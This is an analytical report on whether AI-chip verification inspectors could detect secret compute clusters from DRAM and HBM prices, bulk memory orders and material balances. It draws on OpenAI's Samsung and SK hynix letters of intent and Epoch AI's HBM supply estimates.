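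### How elastic is the demand for DRAM?

Flamm, an economist, estimated an elasticity of about −1.5 for one-megabit chips from quarterly data for 1985 to 1989. The standard error is 0.49, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.5 to −2.5. He warned that there was little reliable information on the subject. Earlier estimates ranged from −1.8 to −2.3, but they did not separate the effect of falling prices from the effect of a growing economy. *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2008) reports a much stronger response of −3.03, using data on many generations of DRAM from 1974 to 2004.

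Both studies probably overstate how elastic demand would be in the case of a hidden cluster, because they measured demand for individual generations of chips. When one-megabit chips became expensive, a computer maker could use more of the previous generation or move to the next one sooner. Buyers cannot make these substitutions when the price of all DRAM rises. Unlike the studies, Hutcheson, an analyst at VLSI Research, called the market highly price inelastic in 2010, meaning that purchases respond little to prices.

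The boom of 2017 and 2018 fits Hutcheson's view better. DRAM cost 47% more per gigabit in January 2018 than a year earlier, according to Evertiq. From May 2017 to January 2018, shipments grew at an average annual rate of 13%, while the three big producers considered about 20% normal. If buyers would have taken 20% more memory at the old price, the price rise reduced their purchases by only about 6%, which implies an elasticity between −0.1 and −0.2. That assumption is doubtful for a boom, and if demand would have grown by 30% at constant prices, the elasticity would be between −0.3 and −0.4.

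A fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, provides a cleaner test because it cut supply suddenly and for reasons unrelated to demand. The plant made more than 10% of the world's DRAM wafers, and the fire stopped production on September 4, 2013. DRAMeXchange estimated that the company would lose at least two months of the plant's production, or about 260,000 wafers. *Global 4Q13 DRAM capacity to reduce 5.7%* (Chai, 2013) estimated that world capacity would be 5.7% lower in the fourth quarter than in the third. Losing 5.7% of supply affects other buyers in much the same way as a new customer who takes 5.7%. In 2026, that customer would be buying about 1.2 million H100s in a quarter.

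The spot price rose by about 20% within a day, according to TrendForce's *Fire Accident in SK Hynix May Lead to Potential Shortage* (2013). DRAMeXchange's *Impact from SK Hynix’s Fire Incident Continues* (2013) reported that within three weeks the spot price of the main PC chip was 36% higher than before the fire, and that analysts expected September contract prices to rise by at least 10%. Dividing 5.7% by the 36% and 10% increases gives a combined elasticity of about 0.16 for the spot market and at most 0.57 for the contract market.

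A secret purchase of the same size would probably have moved prices less, because some of the price rise was a reaction to news of the fire. Module makers stopped quoting prices and sold only small quantities while they waited to learn more, and PC makers looked for other suppliers.

### The smallest cluster that would raise prices by 5%

The table below gives the price effect for four values of the combined elasticity. The lowest, 0.2, is close to the spot market's response to the fire. A value of 0.5 seems the most realistic for contract prices over a single quarter in a tight market. The value of 1.5 is Flamm's estimate, and 3 is Siebert and Zulehner's.

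| Purchase | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s in one quarter | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.03% | +0.02% |
| 100,000 H100s in one quarter | +2.5% | +1.0% | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| 1 million H100s in one quarter | +25% | +10% | +3.3% | +1.6% |
| 1 million H100s over two years | +3.1% | +1.2% | +0.4% | +0.2% |
| **Smallest cluster for +5%, one quarter** | 200,000 | 510,000 | 1.5 million | 3.1 million |
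| **Smallest cluster for +5%, two years** | 1.6 million | 4.1 million | 12 million | 24 million |

The smallest purchase that would raise the price by 5% is 5% of supply times the combined elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, that is 2.5% of supply, or 250 PB bought in one quarter. At 490 GB per chip, this is enough memory for 510,000 H100s. The chips alone would cost $16 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Such a cluster would draw roughly 700 megawatts, so an inspector might well notice the buildings in satellite images before seeing any effect on the memory market.

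For purchases spread over two years, the two right-hand columns are more realistic than the left-hand ones because elasticities are higher than in a single quarter. Phone makers have time to design products with less memory, and suppliers have time to improve their manufacturing processes and open new cleanrooms. Spreading out purchases helps a secret buyer because the project takes a smaller share of output at any time and the rest of the market can adapt.

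### Forecast errors when nobody is hiding

Even a 5% rise in memory prices is useful to an inspector only if it stands out from what would have happened anyway. The inspector would need to forecast prices from known demand and look for prices above the forecast. TrendForce's published forecasts show roughly how well professionals with good access to the industry can predict prices.

TrendForce (2025) first forecast that memory prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It raised the forecast to 18–23% in October and to 45–50% in late November, and the last range matched the actual increase. Taking the middle of each range, prices ended the quarter about 33% above the level in the original forecast. They were 22% above the level in the October forecast, which was made when a third of the quarter had passed.

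The forecast price increase for the following quarter, the first of 2026, also rose, from 55–60% to 90–95%, according to TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). The new forecast put prices 22% higher than the earlier one implied. In September 2025, TrendForce still expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026, although by less than it had previously forecast.

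These forecast errors can make the formula imply clusters that don't exist. With a combined elasticity between 0.2 and 0.5, a secret purchase would have to include very roughly 1 to 3 million H100s in one quarter to push prices 33% above a forecast. An inspector who trusted the original forecast for late 2025 could have concluded that someone was secretly building the largest AI project in the world. Prices actually exceeded the forecast because cloud companies ordered more server memory than analysts had expected, and suppliers knew who those companies were.

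Using later forecasts would not solve the problem. By late November, TrendForce could see the prices that buyers and sellers had already agreed for much of the quarter. A forecast based on those prices would be more accurate, but it would already include the effect of any secret purchase, making it less useful for finding an unexplained rise.

A price threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms would miss large hidden purchases. Suppose an inspector's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, which is better than TrendForce managed in late 2025. If the inspector investigates whenever prices are 5% above the forecast, ordinary errors will cause a false alarm in almost a third of quarters. Raising the threshold to 20% would reduce false alarms to about one every 11 years, but it would miss any purchase smaller than about 800,000 H100s in a quarter, or 2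 million at the more realistic elasticity of 0.5.

Forecasts have been more accurate in calmer periods. In July 2026, TrendForce forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter, and its later estimate was the same. But that range is five percentage points wide, as large as the effect the inspector would be looking for. Published figures for the same quarter can also differ. In October, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) attributed a third-quarter figure of about 40% to TrendForce. That figure may cover different products, but an inspector would have to resolve such differences before looking for a 5% anomaly.

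Forecasts can also be too high. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce lowered its forecasts for DRAM and flash revenue in 2027. If inspectors start from a forecast that is too high, a secret purchase can raise prices without taking them above the expected level.

An inspector working under an agreement might forecast better than TrendForce, because countries would have declared their large AI purchases in advance. Cloud companies' unexpected orders were a major cause of the forecast errors in late 2025, and declarations could remove much of that uncertainty. Declarations would not cover demand from phone and PC makers, or buying by traders and other firms that expect shortages. Forecasts might become accurate enough for the inspector to notice a purchase of a million chips in one quarter, but the effect of a 100,000-chip cluster would still be too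 small to distinguish from forecast error.

### The conditions that suit a price signal best

The average price of all DRAM also reflects demand from phones, PCs and televisions, which dilutes the effect of an AI cluster. It might be more useful to watch a smaller segment that AI clusters depend on, most obviously HBM. TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up 10% of all DRAM bits in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*. If the share was the same in 2026, factories made about 1 EB of HBM a quarter. The HBM in 100,000 H100s would be 0.8% of that, while the cluster's share of the whole DRAM market would be 0.5%. HBM is a small part of DRAM output, but AI companies already buy so much of it that one more cluster makes little difference.

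HBM prices are also hard to predict. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that TrendForce reversed its forecast of a fall in 2026 when suppliers moved capacity to DDR5 and large buyers ordered more HBM3e. HBM3e had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and TrendForce now expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. TechInsights found in the second quarter that HBM was already selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM, although it costs about three times as much to make. The price of HBM relative to conventional DRAM can fall by three-quarters for known reasons, so a change of a few per cent is not evidence of secret buyers.

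Graphics memory is a smaller market. If it accounts for 5% of DRAM output, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips with 80 GB of GDDR7 each would take 1.6% of a quarter's supply of graphics memory. That would raise the price by about 3% at an elasticity of 0.5, or 8% at 0.2. SK Hynix had been the largest supplier of graphics memory before the Wuxi fire. After the fire, several graphics chip companies had no more than a month's stock and had to look for new suppliers immediately. Yet the price of the most popular graphics memory chip rose by 20% in three weeks, less than the 36% rise for PC memory on the spot market.

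By late 2026, AI chips were already the main source of growing demand for GDDR7. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that output was limited because suppliers were giving their most advanced capacity to server memory. Some PC brands were considering a return to the older GDDR6, whose makers were leaving the market. A rise in the price of either type could therefore be explained without a hidden cluster. The rise would also fade within a few months if suppliers moved wafers into the more profitable product.

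A large order would be hard to detect from prices in a slack market, even though other customers are buying less, because suppliers have unsold stock and idle machines and can serve a new customer without raising prices much. If their supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is −0.5, buying 100,000 H100s in one quarter raises memory prices by about 0.2%, and buying a million raises them by about 2%. Producers would notice their stocks shrinking faster than expected, but outsiders would need access to their inventory figures to see this.

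Prices in a weak market can be just as difficult to forecast. *The DRAM crash of 2008* reports that in January 2008, even after 2007 had ended, the research firm iSuppli estimated that year's revenue decline at 3.95%, when it was actually 7%. The firm also forecast slight growth in DRAM revenue for 2008, just before a severe slump. A secret buyer would be easiest to detect when factories are full and all other demand is steady, but those conditions rarely occur together because factories usually fill up when demand rises unexpectedly.

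Prices are most likely to reveal a sudden purchase on the spot market. If spot traders handle 5–10% of output, as DRAMeXchange estimated, they sell 500–1,000 PB of memory in a quarter. The DDR5 for 100,000 H100s would be 2.5–5% of that, enough to raise spot prices by 5–25% at elasticities of 0.5 to 0.2. This is the only case in which a cluster of that size could have a clearly visible effect on prices. A careful buyer could avoid it by using contracts or by spreading purchases over a year or more. The HBM inside the AI chips would not pass through the spot market.

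An inspector could compare spot and contract prices to separate such a purchase from the general trend. An AI boom should raise both, while a buyer who cannot get a contract should raise the spot price more. But spot prices react within hours, and contract prices change only when buyers and sellers next negotiate, so any news opens a gap between them, as the 2013 fire did. In October 2025, according to TrendForce, spot sellers held back memory because they expected higher prices, and module suppliers stopped giving quotes. The gap can also grow when manufacturers send less memory to module makers. Han reported in September 2026 that module makers had received notices about supply from their suppliers while manufacturers were committing more output to long-term agreements.

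### Rationing and fixed-price contracts

The formula assumes that prices rise until supply and demand match, but in 2026 suppliers often rationed memory instead. If a supplier gives 0.5% of its output to a secret buyer and cuts everyone else's deliveries by 0.5%, the price need not change. A PC maker that expected a million memory modules would receive 995,000, a shortfall it would hardly notice in a market where industry sources expected deliveries to shrink by 30–50%.

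TrendForce wrote in February 2026 that suppliers had to allocate capacity based on their estimates of each customer's actual demand, while balancing supply among their most important customers. Even large PC makers with guaranteed allocations were running down their inventories. Part of the shortage therefore appeared in delivery quantities and inventories instead of prices, and part of the effect of a secret purchase would too.

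The price ceilings cover nearly half of all purchases. Buyers at their ceiling have no reason to cut orders when the market tightens further, so the other buyers have to make all the cuts. In principle, the price those other buyers pay should rise about twice as much as it would without ceilings, while the average price across the market should rise by the same amount. An inspector could therefore see a larger price change by watching only the buyers without ceilings, provided that suppliers let those prices rise instead of rationing the memory.

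The published data make that hard. 蘇 reports that some sellers' server memory prices rose more slowly than the market average in the fourth quarter of 2026 because long-term agreements kept them within a set range. SK hynix's prices also lagged because of its long-term contracts, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). When such a contract comes up for renewal, the supplier's average price can jump without any change in demand.

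Negotiations can also take so long that a price reflects market conditions from months earlier. In *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026), TrendForce expected buyers and suppliers of phone memory to settle third-quarter prices later than usual, because phone makers had already restocked and were in no hurry. It also expected SK hynix and CXMT to raise prices more than Samsung if they tried to catch up with Samsung's already high prices. Such increases can happen without any change in demand.

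### Why a price cannot identify the buyer

The formula takes into account the size of a purchase but not who made it. Making the memory for 100,000 H100s and their servers takes as much factory capacity as making the memory for about 3 million PCs with 16 GB each. A successful new laptop could therefore have the same effect on the average DRAM price.

Falling demand from other buyers can completely hide a purchase. Suppose PC makers normally ship 65 million machines a quarter with 16 GB each. If their shipments fall by 20%, as they did in 2026, this frees about 208 PB of memory, enough for more than 400,000 H100s. A secret project could buy all of it without changing prices. Inspectors would notice something wrong only if they had predicted how far prices should have fallen. They would have little reason to expect a fall if PC sales were weak during a shortage.

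Comparing the prices of several memory products can help narrow down who is buying. If the price of server memory (RDIMMs) rose while the price of phone memory stayed the same, that would suggest a buyer of servers, at least until suppliers moved capacity between the two. But thousands of companies buy servers, and the largest AI developers buy far more than a hidden cluster would need. An inspector would need to know who placed an order to tell whether it was declared or secret.

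## What do bulk memory orders reveal, and when do they mislead?

Unlike a price, a bulk order identifies the customer. But the quantity may be a target for a later year or an upper limit, or the order may duplicate others. The quantity attached to OpenAI's October 2025 deals with the two Korean suppliers was about 40% of world DRAM output, but the only direct delivery the press reported over the following year would take about 1.5%. Orders are better evidence when the buyer has paid in advance and the product has few uses, as with the HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024.

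### OpenAI's letters of intent

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president and the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group in Seoul. Samsung and SK hynix agreed in letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, a programme of very large data centres that OpenAI is developing with Oracle and SoftBank. Such letters describe planned business but usually do not oblige anyone to buy or deliver.

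All the announcements gave the figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but the companies described it differently. OpenAI (2025) called it a production target for the two suppliers. SK Group (2025), the parent of SK hynix, called it the most HBM that OpenAI would need, and Samsung (2025) called it a projection of OpenAI's demand for DRAM in general.

| Company | Meaning of 900,000 wafers a month | What the supplier would do |
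|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joint production target | "Plan to scale up production" |
| SK Group | OpenAI's HBM demand, at most | Build a production system able to meet it |
| Samsung | OpenAI's projected DRAM demand, at most | "Contribute toward meeting this need" |

None of the announcements gave a price, a minimum quantity, a delivery schedule or a prepayment. SK Group wrote that further talks would settle the volumes. Each supplier also cited the full 900,000 wafers a month, so adding the two announcements together would give 1.8 million, twice the target. South Korea's president spoke of a single letter "signed by the three companies", according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*.

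A figure in wafers also doesn't determine how much memory OpenAI would get, because a wafer yields about three times as many bits of DDR5 as of HBM. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* summarises Korean press reports that much of the demand was expected to be for HBM, and that SK hynix's HBM capacity at the time was about 160,000 wafers a month.

### Where the 40% estimate comes from

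Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* started from an estimate that the world's DRAM factories could process 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024. Adding expected growth of 8.7% gave about 2.25 million for 2025, and OpenAI's 900,000 wafers would be 40% of that. A Korean report carried by New Kerala, an Indian news site, put world production at 1.5 million wafers, which would make the share 60%. Samsung and SK hynix together could process only 1.1 to 1.15 million, according to estimates in DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift*, so they would have had to give OpenAI about 80% of their output.

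These percentages compare a future target with capacity in 2025. On the day of the meeting, The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 900,000 Wafers Ordered Monthly by OpenAI* reported that the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said the suppliers would theoretically need about two new factories to meet the request. According to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an article from an investment firm's research arm, he also said that OpenAI wanted the wafers "in 2029". One industry source quoted by DIGITIMES read the figure as an outlook for the next five to ten years. If world capacity grew by 10% a year, 900,000 wafers a month would be about 27% of it in 2029, and part of that would come from factories that did not exist when the companies signed.

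The target is also much larger than OpenAI's known plans require. Burch estimates that a complete 10-gigawatt Stargate would need less than 30% of a year's supply at the target rate. The article's own inputs give 14%, since 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each would use 1.5 million of the year's 10.8 million wafers. The H100 figures used earlier for hidden clusters give 22%. Ten gigawatts would run about 7.3 million H100s, whose memory takes up 3.6 EB of DRAM capacity, while 40% of world output would provide 16 EB in a year.

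Burch offers two explanations for the gap. OpenAI may be securing supply for later growth, or it may want to keep memory scarce so that people can't run AI models on their own devices. No direct evidence supports the second motive. The calculation also mistakes the target for a purchase. An inspector who did the same would wrongly conclude that more than 12 EB of memory a year was missing from OpenAI's declared data centres, enough for about 25 million H100s.

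### What OpenAI had ordered by late 2026

The first specific quantity appeared in March 2026, when the *Korea Economic Daily* reported that Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 in the second half of the year. *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (Yang, 2026) relayed the report, which cited unnamed industry sources. Samsung declined to comment. The memory was for OpenAI's first in-house AI chip, developed with the chip designer Broadcom.

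Eight hundred million gigabits is 100 PB. At a trade ratio of 3, making it takes as much factory capacity as making 300 PB of conventional DRAM, or 1.5% of world output over six months. OpenAI's chip, now called Jalapeño, carries 216 gigabytes of HBM4, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026). At that size, the planned supply would be enough for about 460,000 chips.

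That is still a large order for the HBM market. SamMobile (2026) puts it at about 7% of Samsung's HBM output for the year and 15% of its HBM4. Only Nvidia and AMD would receive more HBM4 from Samsung, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026). There is no public confirmation of how much Samsung has delivered.

In November 2026, 13 months after the letters, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the 900,000 wafers as a production target, not a binding order. Altman had just visited both suppliers again, but neither announced a new memory deal afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. In September, an OpenAI manager had said the company was working with Samsung on its next chips, but TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen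 Chips* (2026) relayed a warning that it was too early to infer an order from this.

OpenAI's direct purchases are a poor measure of the memory it uses. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that OpenAI still bought Nvidia's systems indirectly, through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The memory in those systems would appear in Nvidia's and the cloud companies' orders. Public records could therefore exaggerate OpenAI's plans by including a target of 900,000 wafers, while leaving out most of the memory it was already using.

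### Did the letters cause the price surge?

Some commentators blame the letters for the shortage. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, for example, argues that a non-binding promise changed suppliers' priorities and prices across the industry, and cites Micron's exit from the consumer market as evidence.

Prices had started rising before the letters. Burch reports that Sandisk, which makes flash memory, raised its prices by 10% in early September 2025, and that Micron announced a 30% increase within the next two weeks. In early October, TrendForce warned that the letters could prolong "the current uptrend".

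However, the steepest rises came afterwards and were much larger than TrendForce had first forecast. The dates show that the letters did not start the surge, but not whether they made it worse.

If OpenAI's orders raised memory prices, they probably did so through expectations. The first reported deliveries to OpenAI were due in the second half of 2026, so it was not taking 40% of any supplier's output in late 2025. But a PC maker who read that figure might have bought memory early, and a supplier might have held out for a higher price. Spot prices had jumped in the same way after the Wuxi fire in 2013, long before customers could have run out of chips.

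Other buyers were actually buying large quantities of memory at the same time. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had placed open-ended orders for as much memory as suppliers could deliver, regardless of price. DRAM stocks had fallen from 9.5 weeks of consumption in July to three weeks in early December, according to Burch. Micron, which had no part in OpenAI's letters, attributed its exit from consumer memory to the general growth of data centres and its wish to serve larger customers. Nobody has separated the effect of the letters from that of these purchases. The letters may have hastened the surge, but cloud companies' orders for server memory explain much more of it.

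### How buyers create false demand

Orders tend to swing more than actual use as they pass from shops back to factories, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop sells 100 memory modules a week and keeps four weeks' stock. If sales rise to 110 a week, it needs 440 modules in stock instead of 400. It orders 110 to replace what it sold and 40 to build up its stock, so a 10% rise in sales produces a 50% rise in that week's order.

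*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains how rationing makes the distortion worse. Suppose ten server makers need 100,000 modules each, but suppliers can make only 800,000 and divide them in proportion to orders. If everyone orders what they need, each firm gets 80,000. If one firm orders 200,000, it gets about 145,000 and the others get about 73,000 each. The others then have good reason to double their orders too. Once all ten have done so, each gets 80,000 again, but suppliers now have orders for 2 million modules, which is 2.5 times what they can make, even though the server makers' real need is only 25% above supply.

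Now suppose production rises to 1 million modules. Suppliers can fill half of every order, which gives each firm the 100,000 modules it needs, and the firms cancel the rest. Outstanding orders fall by the half that was canceled, even though server makers are receiving more memory than before.

Buyers can also send the same order to several suppliers, accept the first delivery and cancel the rest. Lee and colleagues describe customers doing this during DRAM shortages in the 1980s. A project that needs 100,000 modules could appear as three orders of 100,000, one each at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. An inspector who saw only one supplier's books could not detect the duplication, and adding up all three suppliers' orders would make the project look three times its real size.

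In October 2026, SK hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, told analysts that customers were requesting more than twice the volume the company could supply. That may be an accurate count of requests, but in the server makers' example, a 25% gap between need and supply produces an even higher ratio of requests to supply. HBM customers probably have less room to exaggerate, because suppliers can compare their requests with the number of AI chips those customers can get made.

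It is unclear how many orders in 2025 and 2026 were false. Suppliers evidently doubted some of them, since they were allocating capacity by their own estimates of real demand. The open-ended orders from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were probably genuine, since the companies were ready to pay for whatever arrived. But such orders specify no quantity, so an inspector could not compare them with a company's declared data centres.

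Hoarding involves real purchases, but the memory goes into a warehouse. Lenovo's finance chief, Winston Cheng, said in late 2025 that the company's memory inventory was about 50% above normal because it expected further price rises. Most PC makers' inventories were falling at the time. Suppose a PC maker ships 16 million machines a quarter with 16 GB each, and normally keeps one month's supply of memory. Increasing that inventory by 50% would take about 43 PB, almost as much as the 49 PB that a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need.

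### The HBM stockpile of 2024

Chinese companies including Huawei and Baidu bought unusually large amounts of HBM from Samsung in 2024 because they expected the United States to restrict its sale to China, according to three unnamed sources that August. Wu, a reporter at the news site BTW, reports one source's estimate that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The United States did restrict HBM sales to China in December. The purchases were legal and broke no agreement, but they are a rare case in which memory buying revealed the buyers' strategy.

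The purchases were easier to interpret because they were for HBM, and a company that stockpiles HBM is unlikely to be preparing to make PCs. Most of the Chinese demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the newest type. The expected restrictions also gave the buyers an obvious reason to hurry.

Even so, we can't tell from the 30% figure how much they stockpiled, because the source gave no earlier share for comparison. Ordinary growth may account for part of that share. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners in Singapore, pointed out that American AI companies had already booked the other manufacturers' capacity, which left Samsung as the main source for Chinese firms.

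People with knowledge of the sales told journalists about the stockpiling, and unnamed industry sources revealed OpenAI's HBM4 supply from Samsung. Large HBM deals may be hard to keep quiet, since there are so few makers and buyers. But we can't tell from these two cases how often such deals leak, because a deal that stayed secret would leave no public record. Leaks can also come late: the Chinese companies had been increasing their purchases since the beginning of 2024, so they had at least half a year of deliveries before the reports appeared. A buyer who was breaking an agreement would take more care, perhaps by ordering through a front company.

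### Which features of an order carry information?

Binding terms make an order much stronger evidence, because the buyer loses money by cancelling. An inspector should look for a minimum quantity and a cancellation fee, or a duty to pay even if the buyer refuses delivery. Press reports often leave unclear whether a deal is binding. In July 2026, Samsung and Broadcom announced a five-year deal worth about $200 billion. AFP's *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026) called it a memorandum of understanding, which is often non-binding, while Fortune (2026) wrote that Samsung had "won a contract". The deal also covers the manufacture of Broadcom's own chips, so only part of the money would pay for memory.

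A supplier's sales forecast can be a better guide than a deal's headline value. Nvidia also had a letter of intent with OpenAI for a $100 billion deal, but Kress said Nvidia had left the deal out of its forecast of roughly $500 billion in sales for 2025 and 2026. Claims that a supplier has sold out need the same scrutiny. SK hynix said in October 2026 that it had effectively accounted for its production through 2029, but Jie explains that this included both firm contracts and volumes still under negotiation.

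Prepayment makes false orders expensive. At the average DRAM price of late 2026, a 64 GB server module costs about $970, so a buyer who ordered 100,000 modules too many and paid a 10% deposit would risk nearly $10 million. The chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that makes controllers for flash memory, said in February 2026 that at least one memory manufacturer was demanding three years' payment in advance. A prepaid order shows that the buyer really wants the memory, but a hoarder who expects prices to rise might also pay in advance.

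The type of memory indicates what the buyer could do with it. An inspector can convert an HBM order into a rough number of AI chips, as with the 460,000 Jalapeños. An order for server modules can't be converted this way, because the modules could go into any kind of server. An order for wafers is even harder to interpret if the supplier and customer have not yet decided which chips to make from them. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would receive uncut wafers, but the publication did not know who would turn them into finished memory.

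Delivery addresses often don't show where memory will be used, because HBM goes to a chip packager and server modules often go to a server assembler. An address is most useful when the product wouldn't normally go there, for example when a supplier ships HBM to a company with no known way to package AI chips, or ships server modules directly to an undeclared site.

The same test applies to the buyer's business. Extra PC memory at Lenovo has an obvious commercial explanation. If a company that had never sold servers bought 43 PB of server memory, about 670,000 modules of 64 GB, an inspector would have good reason to ask where the modules were going. The inspector would have to compare the order with the company's past purchases to notice the mismatch. Such a mismatch may also have an innocent explanation. In about a year, OpenAI went from buying no HBM directly to planned purchases that would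 make it one of Samsung's three largest HBM4 customers, because of a chip project it had already announced.

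## Can memory output be matched to known AI chips to find what is missing?

Public estimates are too rough to reveal a cluster of 100,000 H100s by comparing memory output with known AI chips. The HBM in such a cluster would have cost about $120 million in 2025, when roughly $3.5 billion worth of HBM did not go into the chips of the four largest designers. The second figure could easily be wrong by $2 billion. This method, called a material balance, has an advantage over tracking prices, because memory that a secret project buys slowly still leaves a gap in the total over several years. But an HBM balance can only help find AI chips made in secret. If a front company buys ordinary Nvidia chips, their memory counts as Nvidia's, and an inspector has to look for missing chips instead.

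### How nuclear inspectors use a material balance

A material balance starts with the opening stock, adds everything that came in, subtracts everything that went out, and compares the result with the closing stock. Nuclear inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy, citing documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the formula:

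MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If its staff measure 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the type of plant. If a plant handles only sealed fuel rods, staff can count them, so its MUF should be zero and one missing rod is a reason to investigate. A plant that processes plutonium as a powder or liquid has to measure it, and some material sticks to the equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that, because of measurement error, the MUF at such a plant is never exactly zero, even when nothing has been lost.

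Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its standard deviation, called sigma-MUF, which combines the errors in all four quantities. If sigma-MUF is 2 kg, chance alone will produce a MUF of 3 kg or more about 7% of the time. If sigma-MUF is 0.5 kg, chance will almost never produce a MUF that large, so an inspector who finds one can be confident that something is wrong.

AI chips can be counted individually, like nuclear fuel rods, because each one has a serial number. Memory makers can also count their HBM stacks, but outsiders have to estimate the number from revenue and market shares. For them, HBM is more like nuclear fuel powder, which can't be counted item by item.

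### How Epoch AI estimates HBM supply and use

Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 are the closest thing to a public material balance for HBM. Epoch AI made them to find bottlenecks in chip production, but an inspector's calculation would have the same form.

Epoch AI estimates supply by dividing one manufacturer's HBM revenue by its share of the market. Micron, for example, reported HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. If Micron had 21% of the market, the market was worth about $9.5 billion. For SK hynix, Epoch AI first infers HBM revenue from disclosures such as the company's statement that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in late 2024. It uses the more informative of the two estimates for each quarter and checks the annual total against outside figures. This gives a market of $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $7.9 billion in the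 second, $9.5 billion in the third and $11.2 billion in the fourth.

It estimates memory use by multiplying the number of chips each designer made by the memory per chip and the price per gigabyte. It then divides by the share of chips that survive packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, because the memory in a failed package is lost. For 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips with 288 GB each, at $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 95%, the result is about $455 million.

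Chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of their HBM to the quarter before the sale. It also adds memory that companies have bought but not yet sold as part of a chip. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including raw materials, unfinished chips and finished ones. Nvidia had also written off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip designed for China, that it could not sell after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this sum into 600,000 to 700,000 chips and counts their memory as used.

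By this calculation, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. In a separate analysis that treats lags and inventory somewhat differently, Epoch AI estimates the 2025 share at over 90%. To gauge the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM than the world supplied, so the upper end of the 90% interval for their share is close to 100%.

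The table shows the residual, the HBM that Epoch AI did not assign to the four designers. The last column converts it into H100s at $1,200 of HBM per chip (80 GB at $15 per GB).

| Period | HBM market | Residual | H100s with the same value of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | $2.65 billion (36%) | 2.2 million |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | $0.94 billion (15%) | 780,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $7.9 billion | About $1.5 billion (implied by the annual total) | 1.3 million |
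| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion | $0.76 billion (8%) | 630,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | $0.34 billion (3%) | 280,000 |
| All of 2025 | $35 billion | $3.5 billion (10%) | 2.9 million |

The annual residual is a more reliable estimate of the missing memory than the last quarter's residual, which would be enough for only 280,000 H100s. Epoch AI advises against reading single quarters closely, because they depend on assumptions about when companies bought their stocks.

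### The test for 100,000 H100s

In its cost estimate for Nvidia's B200 chip, Epoch AI prices HBM3E at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. At those prices, the 8 million GB of HBM in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost between $112 million and $136 million. The H100 uses the older HBM3, whose price may differ, but not by enough to affect the conclusion.

The cluster's $120 million of HBM would account for 0.34% of the HBM market in 2025, or 1.1% of the fourth-quarter market. The annual residual is 29 times that $120 million.

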